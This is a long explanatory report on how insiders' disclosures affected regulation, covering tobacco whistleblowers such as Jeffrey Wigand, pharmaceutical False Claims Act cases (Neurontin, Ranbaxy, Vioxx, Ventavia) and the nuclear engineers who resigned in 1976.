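Jeffrey Wigand, a biochemist, joined Brown & Williamson in 1989 as head of research, and his salary reached $300,000. By Brenner's account, he hoped to develop a safer cigarette and fell out with Sandefur. They argued over coumarin, a pipe tobacco additive that had caused tumours in rats and mice. The company fired him in March 1993 and later sued him for breach of contract after he complained to a friend about his severance terms. It also threatened to withdraw his medical benefits while one of his daughters had spina bifida. He signed a lifelong confidentiality agreement. Wigand told Brenner that he "probably would have gone away" if the company had left him alone.

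Jeffrey Wigand began secretly helping the FDA in 1994, under the code name "Research". He explained the chemistry of additives, including the ammonia that could strengthen nicotine's effect, and apparently helped the agency ask for specific documents. Specific requests were valuable because a tobacco company could answer a broad one by delivering tons of paper. FDA commissioner David Kessler learned who his adviser was only when he saw Wigand's name in a document and asked who he was.

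The television network CBS recorded an interview with Wigand in August 1995 for its programme *60 Minutes*. Its general counsel then warned that Brown & Williamson could sue the network for tortious interference, on the grounds that it had persuaded Wigand to break his confidentiality agreement with the company, even though CBS had not signed that agreement. CBS broadcast the programme without the interview on 12 November. The network was negotiating its own sale at the time, and the family of its chairman, Laurence Tisch, controlled the tobacco company Lorillard. Tisch denied any part in the decision.

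Wigand's evidence became public through a court case instead. Mississippi called him to give a deposition (sworn testimony taken before a trial) on 29 November 1995. He testified even though a Kentucky court had ordered him not to discuss the company and his lawyers had warned him that he could go to jail when he got home. He said the company had cut about 12 pages from the minutes of a scientific meeting, that it had knowingly sent tobacco seed abroad illegally, and that Sandefur had often said in private that nicotine was addictive. *The Wall Street Journal* published extracts from the deposition in January 1996, and CBS broadcast the interview on 4 February.

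Brown & Williamson's lawyers had meanwhile hired an investigator and a public relations consultant to discredit Wigand. They produced a 500-page dossier that mixed serious allegations about his private life with trivia, such as his return of a damaged knife to its maker. The company's side gave it to *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporters checked the claims and found "scant evidence" for them, according to CBS. The most relevant charge was that Wigand had contradicted his earlier testimony that nobody could make a safe cigarette. He later explained that when he gave that testimony, he was still bound by his severance agreement and had not yet seen research from Philip Morris. A jury might not have believed that explanation, but Williams's documents supported his account of addiction and disease.

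### The 1996 rule and its defeat

President Clinton announced in August 1995 that the FDA would act against tobacco, and a year later the agency issued its final rule, which restricted the sale and marketing of cigarettes to minors. The rule did not limit nicotine levels, but it rested on the claim that nicotine is a drug and that a cigarette is a device for delivering it. Justice O'Connor pointed out in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) that the FDA had, since its creation, denied having the authority to regulate tobacco.

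The FDA gave three reasons for finding that cigarette companies intended nicotine's effects. The effects were so widely known that any manufacturer must foresee them, most smokers smoked to get them, and the companies' own research and conduct showed that they designed cigarettes to provide them. Only the third reason required evidence from inside the industry, so the FDA could have made its legal claim without insiders. But the claim would have been easier to attack, because the companies could have kept saying that nicotine was there for taste.

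When the case reached the Supreme Court, Solicitor General Seth Waxman wrote in *Reply Brief for the Petitioners* that the industry no longer challenged the FDA's findings on intent. The FDA still lost in March 2000, by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if cigarettes were drugs, the FDA would have to ban them as unsafe, but Congress had passed several tobacco laws that plainly assumed they would stay on sale. The insiders had helped to win the argument about facts, but their evidence could not settle whether Congress had given the FDA authority over tobacco, and the Court decided the case on that question.

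### From the settlements to the 2009 Act

The states' lawsuits brought quicker results. In June 1997 the companies agreed to pay $368 billion and restrict their advertising in return for protection from many future claims. The deal needed legislation, and it collapsed when a Senate committee raised the price to $515 billion and removed most of the protection. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately. In November 1998 the other 46 states accepted about $206 billion over 25 years and limits on marketing, including a ban on cigarette billboards and cartoon characters. These limits were contract terms and did not give any agency power over what went into a cigarette.

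The federal government sued the companies for racketeering in 1999. When DeNoble testified, the government's lawyers asked him to confirm that Philip Morris's warning letters had come by post, because mail fraud was one of the crimes on which the racketeering charge depended. In August 2006 a federal judge found that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking. She ordered them to publish corrections, but an appeals court had already ruled that she could not make them give up past profits.

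Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco in June 2009, through the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. According to *Smokers' reactions to FDA regulation of tobacco products*, a survey study published soon afterwards, the agency can set standards for what tobacco and its smoke contain, but cannot require companies to remove all nicotine. Companies must disclose their ingredients, changes to their products and their research on health effects. If a law like this had existed in 1983, Philip Morris might have had to give the FDA DeNoble's results.

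### How much of this did the insiders cause?

Former tobacco insiders did not start the FDA's inquiry, which was under way before any of them testified. In a letter of February 1994, summarised by Benowitz and colleagues, the agency proposed that people smoke for nicotine and that companies control its level to sustain addiction. A month later Kessler (1994), in *Statement on Nicotine-Containing Cigarettes*, told Congress that evidence for deliberate control was accumulating. It was the agency that approached DeNoble. However, an anonymous tobacco executive known as "Deep Cough" had helped ABC with the broadcast that raised the pressure that spring.

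The insiders probably did affect how far the FDA went. Kessler told Bergman and Docherty that he realised the FDA "couldn't go back" only after reading Williams's documents. He was speaking after the event and had reason to present his decision as forced by the evidence. Even so, the documents contained the kind of admission his staff had thought they would never find. Wigand must have influenced the rule mainly through his secret advice, because Clinton's announcement came three months before the deposition and six months before the broadcast.

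The president feared losing votes in tobacco-growing states until his adviser Dick Morris polled five of them and found that he would gain by opposing teenage smoking. Scruggs paid for the poll. A less favourable result might have stopped the rule despite the insiders' revelations.

The idea for the state lawsuits came from Mike Lewis, a Mississippi lawyer, after he visited his secretary's mother, who was dying of a smoking-related disease. Her treatment had cost the state about a million dollars. Smokers had lost in court for 40 years because jurors thought smokers knew the risks, but taxpayers had not chosen to smoke. Lewis suggested suing on the state's behalf to Moore, who spent a year preparing before he filed. Williams's papers arrived late in that year and strengthened the case. They also helped Moore recruit other states, but he would very likely have sued without them.

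Those involved disagree about how much the insiders mattered to what followed. Scruggs told Brenner that none of it would have happened without Wigand and Williams, his own star sources. Mike Ciresi, who ran Minnesota's separate lawsuit, said that Mississippi's case had not been important to his "at all", though he was also defending his own record. Minnesota obtained the companies' own files through the court, which suggests that many of the secrets would have come out eventually without the insiders. Bergman, the CBS producer who had persuaded Wigand to talk, is hardly neutral either.

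The Liggett Group, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others in March 1996 by settling with several states. Philip Morris's shares fell 16 per cent in five days, and more states joined the litigation. Liggett's controlling shareholder, Bennett LeBow, said that the company could not survive losing even one state's case, and he was also trying to take over a larger rival. He settled six weeks after Wigand appeared on television. The broadcast may have made defeat in court look more likely, but LeBow also had good financial reasons to settle.

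Governments cared about cigarettes because epidemiology, the study of disease in populations, had linked smoking with cancer. But that link had been public for more than 40 years when they acted in the 1990s, so it does not explain the timing. Widespread knowledge of the danger had even helped the companies in court, where they could say that smokers had made their own choice. The insiders' contribution is easiest to see in the evidence of addiction and concealment, which undermined that defence.

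The insiders influenced the 2009 Act less directly. The Supreme Court had left legislation as the only route, and by 2001 Philip Morris was comparing the competing bills in a spreadsheet, according to *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report Clearing the Smoke*. The company's later support made the Act much easier to pass. The Act is still linked to the insiders through its findings, in which Congress cited the 2006 judgment's conclusion that companies had designed cigarettes to control nicotine and had concealed much of their research. DeNoble had testified on both subjects in that case, but he was one of many witnesses, and by then the government also had millions of pages from the companies' files.

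### What protected the insiders

None of the four appears to have relied on a whistleblower statute. Selling cigarettes was legal, so a scientist who warned about them was not reporting an obvious crime, and there was no tobacco regulator to receive the warning until 2009. Congress helped DeNoble more than any employment law did. A letter from a company lawyer had made him withdraw a paper in 1986, but by 1994 a powerful subcommittee wanted to hear from him, and holding him to his agreement would have made Philip Morris look as though it had something to hide.

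Wigand needed much more help than Williams, who had depended on a rich lawyer and a university willing to go to court. Scruggs and another lawyer represented Wigand for free, a team of investigators rebutted the claims in the dossier, and bodyguards protected him after he received death threats. The FDA hid his identity behind a code name for a time, but his name became public in 1995 after he agreed to testify for ABC in a lawsuit brought by Philip Morris. Later he had some protection as a federal witness. The Justice Department investigated whether Brown & Williamson and its consultant had tried to intimidate him, and in March 1996 a federal judge allowed him to testify to a grand jury without first telling the company.

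Help of this kind went to people whose evidence was useful to someone with money or official power. Williams had offered the same documents for years without success until a lawyer wanted them for a case. Even Wigand got help too late to prevent most of the harm to him. His marriage broke down, and he was teaching high school for about a tenth of his old salary. Brown & Williamson's lawsuit against him ended only when the states made its dismissal a condition of the June 1997 deal.

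## How did insiders' disclosures change the regulation of medicines?

Cigarettes had no federal regulator when DeNoble and Wigand spoke out, but the FDA had regulated medicines for decades. A company must show the agency that a new drug is safe and effective for a particular use before selling it in the United States, and it breaks the law if it submits false data or promotes the drug for other uses. An insider with proof of such a breach can therefore prompt enforcement without waiting for Congress, and may also be able to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered.

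### How a qui tam suit works

A qui tam suit is a lawsuit that a private person brings on the US government's behalf under the False Claims Act, in return for a share of any money the government recovers. The Act dates from the Civil War and punishes people who knowingly make false claims for public money. It applies to drug companies because public programmes such as Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, pay for so many prescriptions. The battery engineer could not sue under the Act over batteries sold to ordinary households, but could if the company had used false test results to sell batteries to the army.

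Appeals court judges Elizabeth Branch (2026), in *Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC*, and Don Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group*, set out the procedure, which has five steps.

1. The insider, whom lawyers call a relator, files a complaint under seal, which keeps it off the public record. The government receives a copy but the company does not.
2. The government investigates. It has 60 days, and a judge can extend the period for good cause.
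3. The government decides whether to join. If it joins, it takes over the main responsibility for the case. If it declines, the relator can continue alone, but the government may still step in later and ask the court to end the suit.
4. The parties settle or go to court. A company that loses owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for every false claim.
5. The relator of a successful suit typically receives 15 to 30 per cent of the recovery. The size of the award depends on whether the government joined and how much the relator contributed.

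The seal on a whistleblower's lawsuit gives investigators time to work before the company learns of the suit, and it temporarily hides the whistleblower's name. It also keeps the allegations from doctors and patients, which matters far more when people are taking the wrong drug than when a contractor has overcharged for office furniture.

### Franklin and Neurontin

David Franklin, who had a doctorate in biology, worked for about five months in 1996 as a medical liaison at Parke-Davis, a division of the drug company Warner-Lambert. Medical liaisons normally belong to a company's research side. *U.S. ex rel. Franklin v. Parke-Davis* (2001), from the federal district court in Massachusetts, summarises allegations that Parke-Davis used its liaisons only to sell. The company allegedly told them to pose as researchers and to recommend up to 4,800 mg of Neurontin a day, when the FDA had approved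 no more than 1,800 mg.

The FDA had approved Neurontin only for use alongside another drug in people with epilepsy. Doctors may lawfully prescribe a drug "off-label", for a use the FDA has not approved, but companies may not promote it for such uses. The Department of Justice's *Warner-Lambert to Pay $430 Million* (2004) describes how Warner-Lambert promoted Neurontin for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine and several other conditions. The company paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" in Hawaii and at the Atlanta Olympics, where they heard talks on off-label uses. When one speaker planned to say something unfavourable, the company placed people in the audience to ask questions that would favour the drug. It recommended Neurontin for bipolar disorder even though a placebo had worked at least as well in a trial.

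Franklin filed his suit on 13 August 1996. Parke-Davis had never billed Medicaid itself, so he argued that the company had misled doctors into writing prescriptions that Medicaid did not cover, and that pharmacists had then claimed payment for them. Parke-Davis asked the court to dismiss the case. In 2001, Judge Patti Saris let part of it proceed, holding that the doctors' and pharmacists' involvement did not break the causal link between the company's statements and the false claims. She confirmed in August 2003 that off-label promotion could support a case under the False Claims Act. Warner-Lambert, which by then belonged to Pfizer, settled nine months later.

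| Part of the 2004 settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Criminal fine, on two counts of misbranding | $240 million |
| Federal Medicaid losses | $83.6 million |
| State Medicaid losses | $68.4 million |
| State consumer protection claims | $38 million |

Franklin received about $24.64 million from the civil part, less than 6 per cent of the total. The states set aside $28 million to repair some of the damage, partly through advertisements that gave doctors better information, according to the Arizona Attorney General (2004).

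The case remained under seal until 21 December 1999, more than three years after Franklin filed it, while off-label sales grew fast. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former soldiers, spent $287,000 on Neurontin in 1994 and $43.2 million in 2002. Not all of that growth came from illegal marketing, but a public warning in 1996 might have reached many prescribers before they got into the habit of prescribing the drug off-label.

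Franklin's influence is much easier to establish than Wigand's, because the Department of Justice traced its investigation to his lawsuit. He did not change the rule, since the ban on off-label promotion already existed, but he showed that breaking it could cost hundreds of millions of dollars and that a former employee could start the case. But prosecutors were already pursuing drug companies over their marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Pfizer to Plead Guilty to Illegal Marketing* reports that TAP Pharmaceuticals had agreed to pay $290 million in 2001 over its marketing of a prostate cancer drug.

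While Franklin's case was under way, specialists disagreed about whether similar cases would follow. In the trade magazine Pharmaceutical Executive, the federal prosecutor James Sheehan called Franklin's case a "green light" for whistleblowers, while James Moorman, the head of a group that supports them, called it an "outlier". Sheehan proved right. *Strategies and Practices in Off-Label Marketing of Pharmaceuticals* (2011), an analysis of whistleblowers' complaints, counts at least six manufacturers besides Pfizer that settled off-label cases in 2010 alone. Ropes & Gray's *DOJ's Granston Memo and Recent Government-Requested Dismissal of False Claims Act Case* (2019), written by lawyers who defend companies, also dates the wave of whistleblower investigations from Franklin's suit.

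### Thakur and Ranbaxy

Franklin exposed false statements about a drug that worked for its approved use, while Dinesh Thakur's evidence cast doubt on whether a company had properly tested its drugs at all. The maker of a generic, a cheaper copy of an existing medicine, has to show that the copy releases the same amount of the drug into the blood at the same rate and stays stable on the shelf. It does not repeat the original clinical trials, so if it invents its test results, the regulator has almost no other evidence by which to judge the copy.

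Thakur joined Ranbaxy, then India's largest drug company, in 2003. The following year, inspectors for the World Health Organization found problems with data that a contractor had produced for Ranbaxy's HIV drugs. Thakur's manager, Rajinder Kumar, asked him to check the rest of the company's products. His team compared what Ranbaxy had told regulators with the underlying records, and found invented or missing data for products sold in dozens of countries. Kumar presented the findings to a committee of the board and left the company soon afterwards. Thakur resigned in April 2005.

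| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2005 | Thakur writes to the FDA under a false name |
| February 2006 | The FDA inspects Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib in northern India |
| June 2006 | The FDA sends the company a warning letter |
| February 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's offices in New Jersey |
| April 2007 | Thakur files a qui tam suit |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of about 30 drugs from two Indian plants |
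| February 2009 | The FDA stops reviewing applications that rely on data from Paonta Sahib |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy accepts court-supervised controls on its data and factories |
| May 2013 | Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleads guilty to seven felonies, and the company pays $500 million |

Thakur received about $48.6 million. His account helped because inspectors visiting a factory see equipment and paperwork, and invented results can look tidy on paper. Someone has to know which original records should exist and ask to see them. Even with that help, three years passed between his first message and the import ban. The FDA also had reasons to hesitate, since blocking a large supplier can cause shortages and raise prices. In November 2011, the agency let Ranbaxy launch the first American generic version of the cholesterol drug Lipitor, although the company was still under investigation.

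Thakur's connection to stricter oversight of foreign plants in general is weaker. The main reform became law in July 2012, ten months before the guilty plea. It made generic manufacturers pay fees that would fund more inspections, required the FDA to choose which plants to inspect by risk instead of location, and allowed the agency to treat a drug as adulterated if its maker delayed or refused an inspection. The import ban had made Ranbaxy a well-known example by then. But dozens of American deaths in 2007 and 2008, which investigators linked to contaminated supplies of the blood thinner heparin from China, had already shown how rarely the FDA visited foreign factories. Manufacturers also had their own reason to accept the fees, because the FDA had a backlog of more than 2,000 generic applications and promised to review them faster.

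Thakur's disclosures probably changed how inspectors worked more than they changed the law. After the Ranbaxy case, the FDA paid closer attention to deleted files and repeated tests, and it banned imports from several other Indian plants. But it often still gave foreign factories weeks of notice, although it could inspect American ones unannounced. The agency did not announce that it would expand surprise inspections abroad until May 2025.

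### Graham and Vioxx

David Graham was an official in the FDA's drug safety office when he testified to the Senate Finance Committee on 18 November 2004. He warned about Vioxx, a painkiller that its manufacturer, Merck, had withdrawn seven weeks earlier. Graham stayed at the agency after testifying, so he was not a departing insider.

Doctors had known of a possible problem since 2000, when patients taking Vioxx in a large trial had several times as many heart attacks as those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck suggested that naproxen might be protecting the heart. The FDA wanted a warning on the label but had no power to write one, and its negotiations with Merck lasted until April 2002. Graham and researchers at the health insurer Kaiser Permanente then studied the records of 1.4 million patients and found that high doses of Vioxx roughly tripled the risk of serious heart disease.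 Graham said his managers had pressed him to soften his conclusions. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004 because another trial had found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients who took it for more than 18 months as among those on a placebo.

Graham told the senators that Vioxx might have caused between 88,000 and 139,000 heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths in the United States. He also said the country was "virtually defenseless" against another such drug, because the officials who approved a medicine also decided whether to act against it later. The FDA disputed his estimate. Callers posing as whistleblowers tried to discredit him with the Government Accountability Project, which was advising him. The group said it traced the callers to FDA management.

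Congress responded in September 2007 with the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act. It allowed the FDA to order label changes for drugs already on sale, require new studies, and demand plans for managing serious risks, for example by limiting who could prescribe a drug. Companies that disobeyed faced fines. The Act also required the FDA to build a system for detecting harm in the medical records of 100 million people. With the power to order label changes, the agency would not have had to bargain with Merck for a year or more over a warning.

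Much of this would probably have happened without Graham. The withdrawal of Vioxx was front-page news before he testified, and on 5 November the FDA had already announced that it would ask the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, to review its drug safety system. The institute's 2006 report recommended many of the powers that Congress granted. Congress also had a deadline, because the law that let the FDA collect fees from drug companies was about to expire. In May 2007, while the bill was moving through Congress, a study linked the diabetes drug Avandia to heart attacks.

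Graham turned attention from Merck to the regulator. He testified to senators with knowledge of how the agency made its decisions, and his complaint implied that the law should change. Congress did not adopt the remedy he and his supporters favoured, a drug safety office independent of the officials who approve new medicines, so his influence on the contents of the Act was clearly limited.

Graham's case shows that an insider does not have to leave for a warning to carry weight. He kept his access to the data and could answer his critics with further work, publishing the Kaiser study in *The Lancet* in early 2005. As a federal employee he had some legal protection when he spoke to Congress, and Charles Grassley, a powerful committee chairman, was watching how the FDA treated him. Franklin and Thakur had no such support inside their companies. Graham took his evidence to Congress because the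 regulator had already heard his concerns and he needed someone with authority over it, whereas Franklin and Thakur had evidence that companies were breaking existing law.

### What 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers described

Famous cases may not be typical. The best evidence about a wider group comes from *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (2010), by Aaron Kesselheim, David Studdert and Michelle Mello. They identified 17 federal qui tam cases against drug manufacturers that were settled between January 2001 and March 2009. They found 42 relators (the whistleblowers who bring such cases) and interviewed 26 of them, 22 of whom had worked for the company they accused.

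Eighteen of those 22 had first tried to solve the problem internally, by talking to their superiors, making a formal complaint or both. Managers typically dismissed the concern or told them to follow orders. Only six of the 26 had set out to file a qui tam suit. The rest decided to file later, for example after consulting a lawyer about unfair treatment at work and learning of the Act.

The relators gave four motives, which often overlapped: personal integrity, concern for the public, a wish for justice, and fear of being blamed if somebody else exposed the fraud. All of them said that the money had not motivated them. People who have received a large award have a reason to say this, but the claim is more believable from those who had not heard of the reward when they first complained. Evidence from other industries is more useful for judging whether rewards prompt reports that would not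 otherwise be made.

At least 18 of the 22 insiders suffered financially, and some lost homes or savings while they looked for work. Thirteen reported health problems that they attributed to stress, including panic attacks, insomnia and shingles, and six described divorce or serious family conflict. Their awards ranged from $100,000 to $42 million, with a median of $3 million. Most thought their award was small for the years they had spent and the damage to their careers, though they generally felt they had done the right thing.

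These figures describe people who won. A relator whose suit failed would have borne similar costs and received nothing, so the financial harm among everyone who files is probably worse. The figures could also overstate the harm if people with painful memories were more willing to be interviewed. The pattern of internal reporting is harder to dismiss, since the law did not require it and complaining to a manager alerted the company. It suggests that many firms had a chance to deal with the problem before it reached a prosecutor.

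### Deterrence or a cost of doing business

The settlements recovered money, but it is less clear that they changed how companies behaved. Neurontin brought in about $2.7 billion in 2003, so the $430 million settlement equalled roughly two months of sales. More than 90 per cent of prescriptions were off-label, according to studies cited in KFF Health News' *Pfizer Settles Neurontin Medicaid Fraud Case for $430 Million*. Pfizer had taken a $427 million charge against its earnings four months before the announcement, according to California Healthline's *Pfizer Agrees To Settle Neurontin Whistleblower Lawsuit for $430 Million*. The government did not bar the company from selling to public health programmes. That penalty would have hurt Pfizer far more, but it would also have cut patients off from its medicines.

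Warner-Lambert's offences over Neurontin counted as felonies because the company had already been convicted under the same law, the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Pfizer replied that the conduct had taken place before it bought the company in 2000, and it agreed to a compliance programme for its sales staff. In 2009 Pfizer and a subsidiary paid $2.3 billion over the illegal promotion of other drugs, at that time the largest health care fraud settlement in US history, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Largest Health Care Fraud Settlement in Its History*. Some of this promotion took place while Pfizer was negotiating over Neurontin, which makes it difficult to blame the earlier case entirely on a previous owner.

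One company's repeat offence does not prove that fines never work, because nobody can count the campaigns that company lawyers stopped. Huge off-label settlements became less common after about 2013, possibly because companies behaved better or because the courts had made cases harder to win. In 2012 a federal appeals court overturned the conviction of a sales representative, Alfred Caronia, holding that the government could not punish truthful speech about a lawful off-label use.

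Drug companies had long argued similarly that doctors need information about off-label uses, which are legal and sometimes standard practice. This is a reasonable objection to a complete ban on promoting those uses, but it does not justify what Parke-Davis did, since the company misrepresented the evidence and paid doctors to listen.

The industry also objects to the size of the penalties. In 2025, a judge in New Jersey ordered Janssen Products, part of Johnson & Johnson, to pay $1.64 billion over its promotion of two HIV drugs. Janssen Products (2025) described this in its appeal brief as the largest judgment in the history of the False Claims Act. Bloomberg Government's *J&J Unit to Fight Historic $1.6 Billion False Claims Act Award* (2026) breaks the sum down into $360 million in tripled damages and $1.28 billion in penalties for nearly 160,000 false claims. Before tripling, the damages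 were about $120 million, so the penalties, at around $8,000 a claim, were more than ten times the government's actual loss.

Janssen gained some unexpected support in August 2025, when the Justice Department told the appeals court that the trial judge had made several errors and that the case should be reconsidered, according to Law360's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC, et al*. Companies also complain about the cost of weak suits. Ropes & Gray notes that the government declines to join many more complaints than lead to settlements, and that some of the declined cases continue for years.

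Whistleblowers nonetheless brought a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the year to September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Health care accounted for more than $5.7 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* notes that the total includes judgments still under appeal, among them the Janssen award, for which the government has not yet collected anything.

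### The constitutional challenge and the government's control

Companies have also challenged the qui tam suit itself, and in 2024 they won an important ruling. Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor in Florida, had sued her employer and related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The government declined to join the suit. A federal district judge ruled that a relator is in effect an officer of the United States, whom the president would have to appoint, and dismissed the case.

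The appeals court rejected that reasoning on 1 September 2026. Branch explained that an officer holds a continuing position, whereas a relator acts in a single case, is paid at most once and only if the case succeeds, and cannot hand the role to a successor. The court agreed with four other appeals courts. But it decided only the question of appointment, and it sent Zafirov's case back for the district judge to consider two further arguments, that the Constitution gives the president alone the power to enforce federal law and that the president has too little control over relators to make sure they enforce it faithfully.

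Three Supreme Court justices have called for closer scrutiny of qui tam suits, and the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the issue to reach the Court soon (*Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge*, 2026). Janssen's appeal, backed by the drug industry's main trade association and the US Chamber of Commerce, looked like the quickest route there, but the judges sent it to a mediator after hearing it in March 2026. Another appeal, in a case that began in Texas, is still pending. The suits remain lawful, and the Justice Department continues to defend them. If the challengers won, the government could still sue companies itself, but an insider whom it ignored could not sue or collect a share of any recovery. Whistleblowers' suits produced more than $5.3 billion in settlements and judgments in fiscal 2025.

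The government's best answer to the argument about control is that it can already end a relator's case. A ruling of 13 November 2026 shows how far that power extends. Brook Jackson worked for about two weeks in September 2020 at Ventavia, a contractor that ran three sites for Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine trial. She told her supervisors that the sites were not following the trial's rules, and then told the FDA. Ventavia dismissed her the same day, saying that she was not a "good fit". She later sued, alleging that Pfizer had given the FDA manipulated data.

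The government declined to join, let her continue, and then stepped in to have the suit dismissed. It argued that her claims had no merit, conflicted with public health policy and would burden its agencies with demands for documents. Willett and the other judges upheld the dismissal without a trial of her allegations. The government's power to have such suits dismissed makes the law easier to defend against the constitutional challenge and allows baseless suits to be stopped. It also makes a relator depend on the government's goodwill, which could be a serious weakness when the warning embarrasses the regulator as well as the company.

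Jackson also lost her separate retaliation claim. The False Claims Act protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government, and the trial judge found that she had not adequately shown that her complaints were attempts to stop such fraud or that Ventavia knew they were. The Act may therefore not protect an employee who reports a danger to patients unless the report also concerns a false claim for public money.

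## What did the nuclear engineers who resigned in 1976 achieve?

On 2 February 1976, Gregory Minor, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh resigned together as managers at General Electric (GE), which designed and sold nuclear reactors, and called in the press. They said that nuclear power itself was too dangerous and that they would now work full time to persuade Californians to restrict it. They did not accuse GE of breaking the law, as Franklin and Thakur later did their employers. The three timed their departure to draw attention to their warning, whereas DeNoble and Wigand spoke out only after losing their jobs.

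### The three engineers and the fire at Browns Ferry

TIME's *The San Jose Three* said the men had good technical reputations and impeccable records. Minor had designed safety and control systems for many plants. Hubbard had designed control rooms and dealt with government regulators. Bridenbaugh led an industry group that reviewed containments, the structures meant to hold in radioactive material if a reactor fails.

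In his resignation letter, Minor (1976) wrote that reactors, their fuel and their waste were not safe, and that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage. He recalled his early work at Hanford, the government's plutonium site, where someone had left a container for his family's urine samples on the doorstep. He also complained that the industry was misleading voters about a measure on California's June ballot. The letter made a general case against nuclear power and did not identify a defect in any particular reactor. Minor was confident that the public would agree with him once it knew the truth.

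A fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where GE had supplied the reactors, had shaken Minor's trust in the safety systems. "I thought we had built in overkill," he told reporters, according to TIME. The fire began in March 1975, when a worker using a candle to look for air leaks ignited the material around some electrical cables. It spread and disabled much of one reactor's emergency cooling equipment, so operators improvised with other pumps to keep the fuel covered with water.

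The fire mattered to engineers because reactor safety depends on backups. Suppose each of two cooling systems fails once in every 1,000 times that operators need it. If the failures are independent, both will fail only once in a million times. But if one fire can destroy the cables of both systems, the chance of losing both depends mainly on the chance of such a fire.

### Pollard and the Indian Point reactors

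Robert Pollard had resigned from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, on 13 January. He was an electrical engineer who coordinated the agency's review of Indian Point 3, a new reactor near New York City. The NRC's chairman, William Anders, heard the news from Mike Wallace of CBS during a filmed interview, according to the NRC (1976). Pollard had handed in his resignation a few minutes earlier. He called the Indian Point plants "an accident waiting to happen". TIME's *Weighing the Evidence* reported that Charles Luce, chairman of the company that owned the plants, replied that the site had run for twelve years without harming the public.

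Pollard was more specific than Minor. Pollard (1976), in *Report on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission Reactor Safety Review Process*, described four problems at Indian Point:

- Pipes that pass through a containment need valves that close automatically or stay locked shut, unless the plant can justify another arrangement. Some valves at Indian Point 3 relied on an operator to close them.
- Water collecting in the containment after an accident could cover some valve motors and stop them working. The owner proposed to raise only a few of the motors.
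- If a large pipe broke, escaping water could spin a coolant pump until its flywheel flew apart.
- Cables and other electrical equipment for separate safety systems were too close together, the weakness that the Browns Ferry fire had exposed.

When Pollard asked colleagues about the valves, they said they knew the design did not meet the NRC's criteria, that other licensed plants were no different, and that it was too late to change this one. In its published evaluation, the NRC said the design met the "intent" of the criteria. Pollard had something close to evidence of a breach, as Franklin did, but the agency that enforced the criteria had already accepted the design. Like Graham at the FDA, he needed to reach people with power over the regulator.

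The NRC replied that its staff had already examined and resolved Pollard's concerns, but it still ordered one inquiry into the technical points and another into how staff made their views known to management. In March the NRC (1976) told a congressman that a special task group had found that each technical subject Pollard had raised had received adequate consideration. This was an internal assessment, reviewed by senior NRC managers.

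### The hearing and the technical reply

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear power for both houses of Congress, had held a hearing on the Browns Ferry fire in September 1975. Its chairman, Senator John Pastore, had promoted the industry for two decades. In *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*, Nader recalled him warning the Senate that after one major disaster "we would close down the whole caboodle." Pastore invited all four engineers to testify. The hearings lasted from 18 February to 4 March, and the committee's published record, *Investigation of charges relating to nuclear reactor safety* (1976), runs to 1,797 pages.

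The three GE engineers told the committee that defects in the design, construction and operation of reactors together made an accident certain, and that only its time and place were in doubt. They supported this with a long list of technical problems. The NRC's staff answered the list on 2 March, and GE said its own answers would have been materially the same.

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of outside specialists that by law reviews reactor licence applications, gave a more independent reply. The day before the hearing opened, Anders asked the committee whether the engineers had raised anything it did not know about, and whether any of their concerns called for action. The committee divided the work among five groups. Its *Working Group No. 4* (1976) records that GE's Gail Ross said at a meeting on 25 March that the industry's critics had "not come up with a single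 new issue".

The engineers raised some safety issues that the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) had not considered. Moeller (1976), the committee's chairman, wrote in *Response to Questions Regarding ACRS Testimony* that the issues were "for the most part" familiar, but he listed six that were new to the committee in whole or in part. Two concerned stresses on the concrete pedestal that supports a reactor, and another concerned the risk that fighting a fire could start a nuclear reaction in stored fuel. Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff had examined these three issues, along with the engineers' complaint that training simulators were out of date, but had not told the committee because they saw no problem. The committee had also never considered making control rooms uniform to reduce human error. This last point looks stronger in hindsight, since a badly arranged control room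 and poorly prepared operators contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The sixth issue was the core spray, which showers water onto overheated fuel after a pipe breaks. GE tested its spray pattern at full scale in cold air, using fans to imitate rising steam. In 1974 a Swedish manufacturer found that real steam could change the shape of the spray, so some of the fuel might get less water. GE repeated the tests with its own nozzles and found a marked effect on some and almost none on others. It argued that the sprays from many nozzles overlap, that each reactor has two spray systems, and that in all but the earliest reactors water rising from below would cool the fuel anyway. The NRC's staff saw no significant danger, though GE was still studying the very early reactors. GE had discussed the problem with the staff in September 1974, but the independent advisory committee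 never received the minutes and learned of the problem only after the engineers had resigned.

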